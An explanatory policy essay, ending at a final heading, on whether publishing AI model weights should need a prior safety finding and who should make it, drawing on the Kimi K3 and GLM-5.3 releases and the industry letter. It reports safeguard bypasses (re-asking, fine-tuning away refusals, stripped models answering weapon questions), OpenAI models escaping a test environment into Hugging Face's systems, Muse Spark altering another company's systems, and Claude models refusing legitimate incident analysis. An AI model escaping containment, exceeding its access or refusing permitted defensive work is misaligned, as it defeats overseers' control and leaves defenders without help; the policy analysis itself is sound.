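# Should publishing an AI model's weights require a finding that it is safe, and who should make that finding?

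## What open-weight release is, and why it cannot be undone

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together they determine how the model responds to an input, such as a question, a photograph or a page of code. Most people use a model through a website or an app, while the model itself runs on the developer's computers. Some developers also put the weights online, where anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. These models are called open-weight, and models that people can use only through a service the developer runs are called closed.

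People disagree about whether a developer should need a safety determination before publishing a model's weights, and about who could be trusted to make one. A safety determination is a recorded judgement on whether the risk is acceptable. The disagreement is sharper than most product safety disputes because a developer cannot take back published weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them as well as run them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that studied open weights for the White House in 2024. A clinic can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a university can teach one a language its developer left out. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals a model was trained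 to give, often for little money.

### Degrees of access

There are several arrangements between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anybody can copy. The table condenses a scale from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). An API, in the third and fourth rows, is an interface through which other software sends requests to the model.

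| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into other software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Published weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
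| Published weights, training data and code | Also study and repeat the training | BigScience's BLOOM |

The important boundary lies between the fourth row and the fifth. Above it, a developer can still update its filters, revoke someone's access, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the whole system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains. Below it, the developer can do none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large open-weight models, so the point can't be attributed to a closed developer's self-interest.

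Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software normally comes with everything needed to rebuild it and a licence with few restrictions. Most open-weight developers do not release their training data or training code, and some restrict how their models may be used. Meta's Llama licences are restrictive enough that Bengio and colleagues do not count those models as open source. The distinction matters less for safety than one might expect, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model, and a licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce against someone running a private copy.

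### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a closed model for a program that will break into a hospital's network. The request is tied to an account, and a filter scans it and may block it before it reaches the model. If it gets through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The person can reword the request until the model complies, but a second filter then scans the answer. The service can also log every request, which makes repeated attempts easy to notice. The developer can ban the account, study the wording that worked, and change the filter or retrain the model, which applies the fix to every user.

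These layers of protection can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate, and a closed developer that sells fine-tuning through its API gives customers another way to weaken the model's refusals. But each success on a hosted service can leave evidence that the developer can act on.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, they escape the service safeguards, such as account bans, filters and logs, because those depend on the developer's servers. The built-in safeguards still come with the file. These are the model's trained refusals and its ignorance of any subject the developer kept out of the training data. But the person can now reword a refused request as often as they like without anyone tracking the attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK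 government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes something similar in its tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

A later patch does not solve the problem either, because an attacker can keep the old version after the developer publishes a corrected one. The problem is milder with honest users, but a company that built its product on the flawed weights still has to hear about the correction and choose to install it, and Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees it will.

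### What a recall would take

A developer that regretted a release could ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to delete the files. That would deter casual users, but people who had already downloaded the files would still have their copies and could share them again. Some releases never had a central point of control. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Even limited sharing can end in full publication. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week they had leaked to the public.

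The size of the largest open-weight models partly limits who can do harm with them today. These models have trillions of parameters (roughly, individual weights). A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2.8 terabytes and needs data-centre hardware to run at a useful speed. The NTIA reasoned that legal measures such as takedown requests work better against such large models, since their users tend to rent commercial machines. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open-weight models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. But size does not limit how many copies exist, and its limit on who can run them weakens as hardware gets cheaper and people find ways to shrink models.

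On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. Anthropic was able to carry out the order because it controlled access to the models. If the weights had been public, foreign users could have kept running their own copies.

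Closed weights can become public through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could hold off the most capable attackers. AISI sees a benefit in the permanence of open-weight release, because it gives users a base that no provider can alter or discontinue. A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment in five years will need the same model.

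### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI made the first prominent attempt to slow a release down in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It was concerned that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This approach, called staged release, gives researchers time to look for problems before each wider release. It works only if the problems appear at an earlier stage and nobody else publishes a comparable model first. Two researchers from Brown University posted their own replica of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original.

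OpenAI then released no open-weight language model for almost six years, though other developers did. In 2023, a US executive order directed the NTIA to weigh the benefits and risks of open weights, and the agency published its report in July 2024. It focused on marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond what is already possible with closed models, weights already in circulation, and other technologies such as search engines. The agency found this hard to assess because most research dealt with models that had already been released, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes the report as concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and as recommending that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved. That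 was a defensible bet for the models of 2024, but a government that waits for evidence of harm from one release can restrict only later releases.

Open models drew closer to closed ones. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models of 2025 performed like closed models released six to ten months earlier. By June 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months.

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot at first offered it only as a hosted service and promised the weights for 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind comparisons preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that visitors see. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*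 (2026) reports that within days parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. The previous year, officials had considered a trade blacklist, a public warning and a rule making American hosts liable for security breaches, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all three.

On 23 July two government testing bodies, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. They also tested it on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs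 code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. So K3, though close to the frontier in general use, was well behind it at hacking. It was still ahead of every earlier open-weight model they compared it with, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

That same week the administration endorsed open weights but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's behalf that opposed a ban and called for mandatory safety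 testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The weights went online that day. Developers anywhere, including in the United States, could now use, copy, modify and distribute them, according to Feng's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). By early August the White House had a framework for companies to voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework excluded open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

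Very little of this official argument was about whether K3 was safe to publish. It was about theft, competition and China.

### What a safety determination consists of

The joint test of K3 was not a finding that the model is safe, though it resembled one. The parts it lacked help define what such a finding is.

Whoever makes a safety finding has to decide what to test and what standard the model must meet. AISI and CAISI tested K3 only for hacking ability, with a selective set of tests, because its hosting setup limited what they could run. They compared K3 with other models, which shows where it ranks but not whether that rank is acceptable. Many large developers now have written policies that set thresholds. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, a certain safeguard must be in place or the model stays private. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly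 because of its hacking ability. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models, because there will be no service safeguards to reduce the risk. They add that, as of November 2026, nobody had set thresholds specific to open-weight models.

The person or body that makes the judgment must also have the power to stop the release. AISI and CAISI had no such power over Moonshot, a company in Beijing, which released the weights on the date it had announced a week before the test appeared. Finally, the judgment must be published so that outsiders can check the reasoning. The institutes did this well, making their scores and much of their method public.

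OpenAI had complete power to withhold GPT-2 and did so for nine months. But it tested and judged the model itself, despite having a stake in the outcome, and it set no standard in advance that the model had to meet.

Even a complete determination would not prove a model safe. Zhang quotes February 2026 testimony to Canada's House of Commons in which David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, said that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. Whoever makes the determination can responsibly certify only that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is partly a value judgment.

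### Whether to judge, and who judges

Whether publication should depend on a safety finding and who should make that finding are separate questions, though they are often confused. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports requiring a finding, and proposes tying each model's degree of openness to demonstrated safety and the context of its release. In a post for Anthropic, Amodei takes a firm position on the first question but doesn't name anyone to make the finding. He says only that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

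Someone can believe that publishing a model's weights should require a finding that it is safe, yet trust none of the bodies that might make that finding. A virologist, for example, may want a judgement before release because she is convinced that some future model could help a small group start an epidemic. She may still think that a developer will find its own product acceptable, that a safety committee will not defy the company that appoints it, and that an auditor wants to be hired again. She may also suspect governments of using a safety power to protect favoured firms. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, raised a similar concern in July 2026, when he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, in a post that Axios quotes. The virologist's doubts about these institutions do not reduce the risk of an epidemic,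 which is her reason for wanting a finding.

She does have to decide what should happen if no judge is good enough yet. She can hold that dangerous weights should stay private until one is, because a mistaken release is permanent, or that they should be released, because a bad judge may also be hard to remove. People who share all her suspicions can disagree about this. She might also ask for several judges with different interests, all of whom would have to approve a release.

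Conversely, someone can trust AISI's testers completely and still not want their findings to decide whether weights are released. On that view, the test of K3 served its purpose as a warning, because network defenders learned from it what attackers would soon be able to download.

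## The case for publishing weights without prior approval

A release gate is a rule that keeps weights private until somebody approves their publication. Its opponents argue that publishing weights does a lot of good, and that a body with the power to refuse permission would do more damage than the releases it stopped. Few of them claim that open weights are harmless. An industry letter of July 2026 is the best-known statement of the benefits, and the White House adviser David Sacks has made the best-known attack on such a body.

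### The letter of 24 July 2026

Eight days after Kimi K3's launch, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced it in his first post on X, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying with narrower legal measures.

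They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think prohibition is the right response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a large community of outsiders can find an open model's weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

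The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google were missing but joined over the following weekend, after their absence had made news (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). The trade publication PPC Land counted 77 names within three days, and Microsoft's copy had more than 270 by 3 August, but Anthropic never signed.

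In Anthropic's reply, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also took the signatories to be claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both claims. The signatories actually wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety, and they never said that defenders gain more than attackers. But their argument depends on something close to that claim, because attackers can download the same weights. Who gains more probably varies with the kind of attack.

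### Power, competition and private data

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review. Three providers already account for about 88% of the AI that American companies use through APIs, Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Kostanyan works for Reflection, an open-model start-up that signed the letter.

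Many users learned in June 2026 what it means to depend on one provider. Anthropic had just introduced a rule that it would keep data from the use of Fable 5 for 30 days. The Commerce Department's order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed, and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off Fable 5 for everyone, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts, and the two models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The British government has since begun to assess what losing American models would cost the country, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn (2026) relays in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

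In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, grants that many people who run the leading laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". This political argument extends easily to opposing prior approval, which would give the companies and officials who already decide who may use the best closed models a say over whether anybody may have an alternative.

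Competition also lowers prices. In September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed one and trailed it by three points on a common capability index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

Amodei agrees that AI concentrates power but blames the technology, since better models need ever more computing power. In an August post on X, he argued that open weights merely shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips. This is mostly right for the largest models, because running K3 takes a data centre. But many companies rent out such hardware, and a customer who falls out with one can take the same weights to another, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

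In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) doubts that openness reaches ordinary people at all. He argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers.

Open weights also let people keep their data private. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends her plans to a company, and a government can ask that company for them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, her plans stay there. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, draws this example from his work training activists with the Human Rights Foundation. He adds that closed services usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models also matter for regulated work and for analysing sensitive data.

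For now, the privacy argument has limited force against a release gate, because the models that a dissident can run at home are small and Amodei's proposal exempts less capable models from testing. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Mozilla celebrates projects such as speech models for the Māori language and a tool that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone. Its technology chief points out that their makers did not ask permission, and under the same exemption they still wouldn't have to. The privacy argument will become stronger as hardware improves and people can run at home the kind of model that a gate would cover.

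### Outside study and local defence

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone examine its inside, which otherwise only the developer's own staff can do. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems can therefore be the foundation for more secure ones. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, says that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

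The letter's signatories rely heavily on the precedent of open-source software, where many people look for flaws and fix them. But a fix only helps if the person running the software installs it. People who run a web server have reason to do so because they are the ones at risk, while an attacker using a model to write malware has none. The comparison does hold for honest users, such as a company that wants to stop strangers from tricking its customer-service model into revealing data. Outside study can also improve the next model and warn people about the current one, but it can't make the current one safe when an attacker is running it.

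A developer could allow outside study without publishing the weights by sharing them only with researchers it chooses. But the weights can still leak, as LLaMA's did, and the developer may choose friendly researchers.

The advocates' best example of local defence comes from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help work out what had happened. Both models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. The staff got further with an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Brookings.

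So investigators sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse. A closed developer could offer vetted defenders a more permissive version, but a company may not have time to apply for it during a break-in. But Hugging Face could have used GLM-5.2 in the same way if Z.ai had waited for a safety finding and the model had passed.

### Rules on use

If publication does this much good, regulators could leave it alone and regulate what people do with the models. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, makes this case in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's records. The model wrote the command, but whoever built the agent gave it access to the database and let it act without a person's approval. A rule requiring a person to approve such commands would have prevented the loss whether the model was open or closed.

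Buytaert once wanted something like the US drug regulator for software, but changed his mind because a general-purpose model has countless uses, whereas a drug has a few intended ones. He now prefers to regulate AI the way governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer may be liable if that customer causes a crash. For AI, he would hold developers responsible for testing and release decisions, hosting sites for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what their systems can do unsupervised, and users for deliberate misuse.

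Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move it to another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* similarly argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures cannot reduce it.

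Rules on use work well for organizations and people that the authorities can find and that have something to lose, such as a hospital or a software company, but they do little about a criminal with a private copy. Buytaert's exception is meant for that case, but it requires clear evidence before release, and he doesn't explain how the government would get it. If developers had to test their models and show officials the results before publishing, much of an approval system would already exist, and the remaining dispute would be over who carries the burden of proof. Without that requirement, officials might not see the evidence until anyone could download the model.

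### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks told a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips, as MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports. In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices known for long queues for driving licences. He expects long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. He also wrote, in a post that Kahn quotes, that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng making a similar objection to earlier licensing proposals. Ng warned that requiring licences for large models would impede open-source development and slow innovation dramatically.

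The length of the review queue depends on which models need review. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), and no office could review them all. Amodei wants to test only sufficiently capable models, which would make the queue far shorter. But people constantly fine-tune popular open models, and the queue would grow again if a rule counted each altered copy of a powerful model as a new release.

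An executive order of 2 June 2026 gives some idea of how long a wait officials have in mind. It describes a voluntary process in which developers may give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). A compulsory month would hurt an open developer. AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and if the gap is similar for other capabilities, a month's delay would widen it by between a seventh and a quarter. However, Moonshot chose to hold back K3's weights for eleven days after launching the hosted service, and the model still caused a sensation, so a quick review could fit into a pause of that length.

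Sacks also complains of regulatory capture, where an industry's leaders shape rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei answers that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leaders down. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the government tests he favours are stricter for the most advanced models. Kahn observes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States.

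The restaurants show that a regulated market can stay competitive, but they are little guide to how quickly a federal office would review a model. Amodei's exemptions should protect small developers, but they offer less protection to an open developer that is catching up, because he also supports testing open models as they approach the frontier. Such a company would face testing at about the time it began to threaten Anthropic's business. That may be the right time, since danger tends to grow with ability, but a competitor would understandably be suspicious.

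### Opposing a ban is not opposing a gate

Sacks objects to any regulatory agency for AI. The letter's signatories take a much narrower position. They oppose prohibition and "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones, but they don't say when those would be justified. They neither endorse nor reject a safety test before release. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to counter any instinct in the US government to ban or limit open models over safety concerns.

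The list of signatories is a poor guide to who would accept a safety finding. More than 270 organisations signed the letter, which opposed a ban, but signing it did not require a position on testing. OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in the week of the letter, and then signed it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that week that Chinese advances reinforced the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage risks. Anthropic also opposes a ban and wants models tested, but it did not sign.

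### Whose interests

Forlini doubts the high-minded language on every side of the dispute and thinks that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit builds on other companies' models and saves money when those models are cheap. OpenAI had to work closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and may not want officials deciding which models companies can offer. On 3 September, six weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, who says he coauthored the letter, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware.

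Closed developers also stand to gain when officials scrutinise their open competitors, as Axios notes. Anthropic had released no open-weight model when Masnick criticised its position that July. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that he opposes one.

OpenAI and Google signed late and under pressure, and they share the industry's interest in keeping officials out of release decisions. Their signatures are therefore less persuasive than they might look, even though limits on open models would help both companies. The arguments about concentrated power and research access don't depend on the companies, because Seger and Venkatasubramanian can make them with no financial interest in selling chips.

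### What cannot be undone

The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted model, but with published weights, harm may be demonstrated too late for a recall. Buytaert acknowledges this more openly than the signatories do. He calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, and accepts that publishing a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

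One reply is that regulation is also hard to undo. An agency set up to review a few dangerous models may find reasons to review more, and open developers driven out of business won't necessarily return when the rules relax. This is a serious drawback, and it may be decisive for someone who thinks extreme concentration of power is itself a catastrophe. But a legislature can repeal a licensing law or give it an expiry date, while no one can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

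Advocates reply more convincingly that permanence only matters if the model is dangerous. A permanent copy of a harmless model is a public asset, and Buytaert had seen no open model that crossed his catastrophic threshold. That may well be true of every model released so far, but the reply only works for the next one if somebody establishes that it isn't dangerous before its weights are released. The reply is therefore a good argument against requiring a government's permission, but a much weaker one against requiring a safety finding.

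## The case for publishing weights only after a finding of safety

The argument for testing first has three premises. Developers cannot take back weights once they have published them, which even Buytaert, who opposes routine approval, concedes. Some models could help someone kill a great many people or cripple the systems a society runs on. Testing a model is a small burden compared with a disaster on that scale. Anyone who accepts all three premises should want developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad enough.

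### Whether a model could do that much harm

The argument is mostly about biological weapons. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help people turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defending a population against such a virus takes years even when all goes well, and he gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

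The evidence that models have reached this point is thin. In July 2025 *Beyond the Binary* compared reports by the National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still took substantial human expertise, though RAND warned that general-purpose models were fast approaching expert level. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* recounts that Anthropic said that year it could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This does not show that the model would. But the premise requires only that some coming model will be dangerous, and a developer would find out which one by testing.

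The evidence on hacking is firmer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that attack through a flaw in other software) without human help. By September GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the government's testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. None of this amounts to mass death, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use these abilities too, but it shows that a worrying ability can pass within months from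 a closed model to one that anybody can download.

Some people who fear AI catastrophe think open weights are the wrong target. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that builds ever more powerful AI inside the leading laboratories, and that today's open models are too weak to do this. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open models. Tse and colleagues likewise leave loss of control off their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The danger inside the leading laboratories is a good reason to regulate them too, but a model far too weak to improve itself could still help someone grow a virus.

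### Whether waiting achieves anything

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) questions whether withholding weights changes much in the long run. It argues that thieves, rival developers and governments will get the same abilities anyway, so withholding weights only delays this.

Even a delay of a few months can help defenders a lot, though. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. Defenders need that time because someone has to write a patch for each flaw and users have to install it. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started the same search on the same day. Closed models also give defenders some warning, because they are good indicators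 of what open models may later do, as the NTIA observed in 2024.

Delaying publication by a few months helps much less against a virus. If a vaccine programme takes years and a rival publishes a similar model within six months, one developer's delay barely improves the public's protection. The case for waiting in biology therefore depends heavily on other developers waiting too.

### What testing costs

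Suppose that testing a model and delaying its release costs $50 million, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Testing pays for itself if it prevents one catastrophe for every 2,000 models tested. But a safety requirement will also block some harmless models. If it wrongly blocks one model in twenty, and each would have brought its users $5 billion in benefits, those errors add an average of $250 million per model tested. The total cost is then $300 million per model, so the requirement has to prevent one catastrophe for about every 330 models tested to pay for itself.

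These figures are invented, and someone who expects an epidemic with millions of deaths would estimate far greater harm. Still, based on these figures, the withholding of good models seems a stronger objection to requiring a safety finding than the cost of testing.

The price does matter to small developers, and Mishcon de Reya thinks they should be exempt, as Anthropic proposes. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would place duties only on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

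This exemption suits hosted models better than published weights, because a small company's hosted service reaches only its own customers, while its published weights can spread as far as Meta's. Under the exemption, a start-up with little revenue could publish a dangerous model without testing it. Anthropic does say that a threshold based on capability may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

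Another drawback of requiring a finding is that the tests may look for the wrong things. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Early rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. By June 2026 he thought binding rules were due, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do. His reasoning supports mandatory tests for hacking more strongly than for biology, because he wrote only that the biological risks "may soon follow".

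### The same test for open and closed models

People who accept the argument still disagree about which tests a model should have to pass. Amodei would put every sufficiently capable model through the same mandatory tests, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights. He compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, although it could not reverse the publication of weights.

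In his July post, Amodei wrote that open models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, but he wants tests to determine whether they do and whether new training methods can reduce the risk.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government's voluntary reviews should include open models, because publishing weights is a business decision that doesn't change a developer's duty to reduce risk. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy says this plan should not exempt the newer model from the testing that the older one needed.

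He is right about accidents like this one, which come from the model's own behaviour and could happen to an honest user. His argument is harder to apply to deliberate misuse. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer may not have worked in a laboratory, but the model clearly no longer refused such requests. Critics conclude that testing an open model is pointless, because criminals will use an altered copy.

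MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. That justifies installing them, but it doesn't explain what passing a safety test would show if testers examined a model that refuses harmful requests and criminals used a version with its safeguards removed. A better reply is to test the stripped version. Tse and colleagues would judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of them through fine-tuning.

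MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. He answers the complaint that only law-abiding people would obey the ban by arguing that downloaders depend on sites such as Hugging Face or on rented servers, both of which American law can reach. He concedes that the law can't easily reach companies and servers abroad, so he hopes for cooperation with China and would require foreign models to pass before they can enter the American market.

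### A stricter standard for published weights

Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open models partly because these models lose the safeguards of a hosted service. They also point out that a developer can't limit published weights to careful people. Once a professional team has removed a model's refusals and posted the result, an ordinary user can run it without knowing how to remove them.

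One proposal sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe enough to publish even if somebody removes its safeguards. A yellow model is tolerable only with precautions, many of which stop working once the weights are published, so its developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. A red model has crossed a red line, and its developer should suspend the release until a new evaluation. The lines depend partly on how well a society can absorb attacks, so a model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next.

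*Beyond the Binary* proposes similar tiers. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it, much as they get medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that verified users might receive some weights for approved purposes only. The sandbox looks safer than the download, given that LLaMA's weights leaked.

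Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate it first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues describe the same release as one "without meaningful safeguards". Both accounts can be accurate, because staging gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the published weights harder to misuse. Both also come from interested parties, since Z.ai helped write the framework and Anthropic sells a rival model.

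### The most open option the evidence supports

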